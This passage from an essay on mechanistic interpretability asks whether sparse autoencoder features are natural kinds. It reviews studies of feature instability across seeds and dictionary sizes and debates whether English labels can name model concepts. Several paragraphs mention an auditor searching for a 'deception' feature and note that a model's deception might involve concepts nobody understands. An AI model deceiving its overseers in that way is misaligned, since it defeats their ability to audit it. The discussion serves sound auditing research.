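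Some philosophers think the category of natural kinds is no longer useful. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, accepts that some classifications are more natural than others but denies that there is a well-defined class of natural kinds. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, observes that recent accounts make a kind's usefulness for human predictions central, and argues that this is defensible but fits conventionalism better than traditional realism. If he is right, a feature's usefulness for prediction doesn't show that it would be a kind without us. This matters little for most practical purposes, because an auditor mainly needs the predictions to hold.

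### Whether features recur when the training is repeated

If a feature marks a real grouping in the model, a second SAE should have a good chance of finding it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting values. The first two SAEs had 32,768 features each and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

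Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the directions that features add. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Older SAE designs that penalise the sum of activations were more stable than TopK, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of that type had found more than 90% of features shared.

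A match with a cosine of 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder is almost certainly not due to chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with any given direction.

Other measurements come much closer to chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 study, compares every measure of stability with its value for random dictionaries. When computing power was limited, SAEs could seem to have finished improving at reconstruction while the similarity between their directions was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement about when features fire and what they do lagged behind. Two features can therefore point the same way and still need different labels. The study recommends reporting several measures together, including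 agreement on new activations.

The way researchers count features can also change the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the measures from Paulo and Belrose but leaves out features that collapsed during training, because their failure to match is not evidence about the model. Using the same seed can instead inflate the number of matches. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Matches between dictionaries in that collection may therefore come partly from their shared starting point.

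Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs with different seeds. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each of the other SAEs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. So features must differ greatly in how reliably they recur.

Paulo and Belrose call the unmatched features orphans. Labels for orphans tend to score worse, but some score well. One orphan was labelled as firing on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label's detection score was 0.87. The orphan's assigned partner in the other SAE was an unrelated feature, with a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other SAE might never have known such a feature was possible.

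*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in a new SAE. Across several models and types of SAE, the stable features, which were likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare strings of letters or words.

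That makes the instability less worrying for a study of how a model usually behaves than for an auditor who needs to find something rare. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, also, the features that fired least often were the ones that failed to recur, and a "deception" feature might be among them.

### When two dictionaries divide the same thing differently

A feature can be unstable even when the group of dimensions it belongs to is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features belong to small groups of dimensions that every SAE finds but divides differently.

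For example, suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. One SAE learns three features, pointing at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Another learns three that point at 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Every feature in the first SAE is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and none counts as shared. Yet both SAEs cover the same two dimensions, and each can reconstruct any time of day by combining its three directions.

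In this case "around midnight" and "around noon" are poor candidates for natural kinds, at least on Ellis's account, because the borders between them lie wherever the SAE happened to put them. The time of day is a much better candidate. Each label applies to a single feature, so we would find the time of day by comparing whole groups of dimensions, not by reading a list of labels.

### Smaller and larger dictionaries

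Changing the size of the dictionary also changes which features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find canonical units. They call units canonical if they are unique (there is only one such list of units), complete (the list leaves nothing out) and atomic (the units have no smaller parts).

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a procedure they called stitching. If the smaller SAE then reconstructed activations better, the new feature had supplied missing information. If it did worse, the feature duplicated information already there and was useful only as a replacement for its counterparts in the smaller SAE. They applied stitching to SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small and to two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

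One new feature in the SAE with 1,536 features fires on "make sure". The nearest features in the SAE with 768 features had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher on text where this feature fires than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. In total, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in the smaller SAE. The smaller SAE had therefore left things out, not just described them more coarsely.

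Larger SAEs also combine properties into single features. In Leask and colleagues' example, a small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the combined features even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. The direction of a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts with labels such as "Science & Scientists", "Famous People" and "German", along with one for words that begin with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked that feature's own label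 out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The parts are informative but incomplete. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction may represent more than famous German scientists. The parts did closely resemble features from an SAE of similar size trained directly on the model, which gives them some support because the two SAEs learned from different data.

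Leask and colleagues make a good case that no dictionary size gives canonical units, but it is less clear that this counts against features being natural kinds. A kind doesn't have to be atomic, since water is a standard example of a kind and consists of hydrogen and oxygen. A list of kinds doesn't have to be complete either, since chemists were right to treat iron as a kind before they had found every element.

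Overlap is a more serious problem, but only on the stricter accounts of natural kinds. A feature for squares can contain a feature for blue squares without difficulty, because every blue square is a square. But a feature for blue things and a feature for squares overlap without either containing the other, which Ellis's account forbids and Dupré's allows. Language describes most things in several independent ways, so a standard that rules out having both "blue" and "square" is probably too strict for features.

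### What instability counts against

The findings about seeds and dictionary sizes are strong evidence that no single SAE gives the one true list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is better seen as one useful way of dividing activation space.

Differences between dictionaries don't show that a model has no true list of features. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, there was a true list, and most types of SAE missed most of it. Instability in a real model could likewise come from the SAE. Weak and strong conventionalism differ over whether a true list exists, and comparing dictionaries with one another can't settle that.

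Williams and colleagues reject the search for one correct decomposition. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and they suggest judging each decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, which Dupré would presumably share, two SAEs that divide a model differently conflict no more than a gardener and a botanist who classify plants differently.

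The view is attractive, but if every dictionary is legitimate, a disagreement between dictionaries can never mean that one of them is wrong. Dupré does require classifications to have an objective basis. For a feature, that should mean more than a good detection score, because features from random networks can also get good scores. A better test is whether a finding from some of a feature's examples, such as the effect of switching the feature off, also holds for the rest. Orphans with almost no effect on the output are unlikely to pass, because there is little about them to generalise.

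Features that recur across seeds are better candidates for natural kinds, but recurrence isn't enough either. One feature that recurred in the experiments by Paulo and Belrose fires on the percent sign. An SAE would probably find it in almost any network that reads the same text, including an untrained one. Two SAEs of the same type may also repeat the same mistake because they share a method. Hacking's argument about microscopes depends on instruments that work differently, and changing the seed is more like using the same microscope again.

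The evidence that a feature is a natural kind would be strongest if the feature recurred across seeds and types of SAE, was absent when the network had random weights, and had the same effect on new examples as on the old ones. Some features may well meet that standard. An easier precaution for an auditor is to train several SAEs and check whether the "deception" feature appears in each. If it appears in only one, it may still be useful, but its failure to activate is weak evidence that the model never represents deception.

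### Whether human words can name a model's concepts

A feature could pass every test above and still have no good English name. When people label a feature, they assume that they can understand what it represents and that a short phrase will convey it.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the assumption about understanding explicit. They call a concept alien if it matters to a model's behaviour but people could never understand it. Their principle of explanatory optimism is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time and good tools. A weaker version applies to most important behaviour rather than all of it. They argue that interpretability can't succeed unless some version of the principle is true.

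They present the principle as a conjecture and give no argument for it. They also don't define the class of intelligences it covers or say how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour, so nobody can test it yet.

Their claim that interpretability depends on the principle seems right if the aim is to explain a whole model, but too strong for smaller aims. Researchers could understand how a model matches verbs to subjects even if they couldn't understand much of the rest of it. An auditor would find it harder to rule out deception, because the deception might involve a concept nobody understands.

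Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They propose new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of text fairly well, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rename its concept "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

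Researchers have also tried teaching a language model new words. Each word gets its own input vector, and training changes only that vector. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts. One word controlled the length of answers, and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, so its answers to prompts containing the word could reveal that concept.

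Explanatory optimism is compatible with the call for new words, because a concept may have no name today and still be learnable. Hewitt and colleagues describe work by Schut and others, who extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four grandmasters. This is evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts. But the researchers had looked for concepts that they could teach, and the grandmasters were among the best players in the world. The result is therefore weak evidence about what share of a model's concepts people could learn.

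An obvious objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough, as in "plural nouns except in recipes". Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use and to combine, just as we could hardly talk about houseboats if we had no word for "house".

They explain why new words would be convenient, but not why they would be more accurate. A new name also carries less information than the old one until someone explains it. Calling a feature "deception" with a small M would warn an auditor not to assume the usual meaning, but so would calling it feature 6510. The auditor would still need to know which kinds of deception the feature misses. Goodman's problem also applies, since a new word has no history of successful predictions, and people would have to build one by testing it.

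Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed, gives a reason to expect this. In his standard example, a gas's energy, volume and number of particles summarise nearly everything that anyone could use to predict its later motion, because the particles' chaotic movement soon wipes out other useful information. This is a fact about the gas, so a human and an alien should arrive at the same summary. If most of the world is like this, capable models should learn concepts that people recognise, and English labels should fit them well.

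Critics reply that even the description of the gas depends on human choices. To define its entropy, for example, physicists divide a continuous range of states into cells, and classical physics doesn't determine the size of the cells. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because changing the cell size mostly shifts the entropy by a constant and doesn't make energy or volume any less useful for prediction. The critics make a stronger point when they note that physics itself uses different concepts at different scales, and that these don't always fit together smoothly. The concepts that suit one scale might be of little use to a model trained on another.

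Their best argument concerns why different models develop similar internal representations. The models have learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, so they may be converging on how people describe the world rather than on how the world is. Both explanations fit the evidence, but the one based on human description requires no assumption about nature.

The second explanation still gives some reason to trust labels on today's language models. If human concepts organise the training text, many features should correspond to them at least roughly. But it doesn't guarantee this for models that learn in other ways. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it had concepts that grandmasters lacked. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. The more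 a model learns from its own trial and error, the less reason we have to assume that an English phrase will fit what it has learned.
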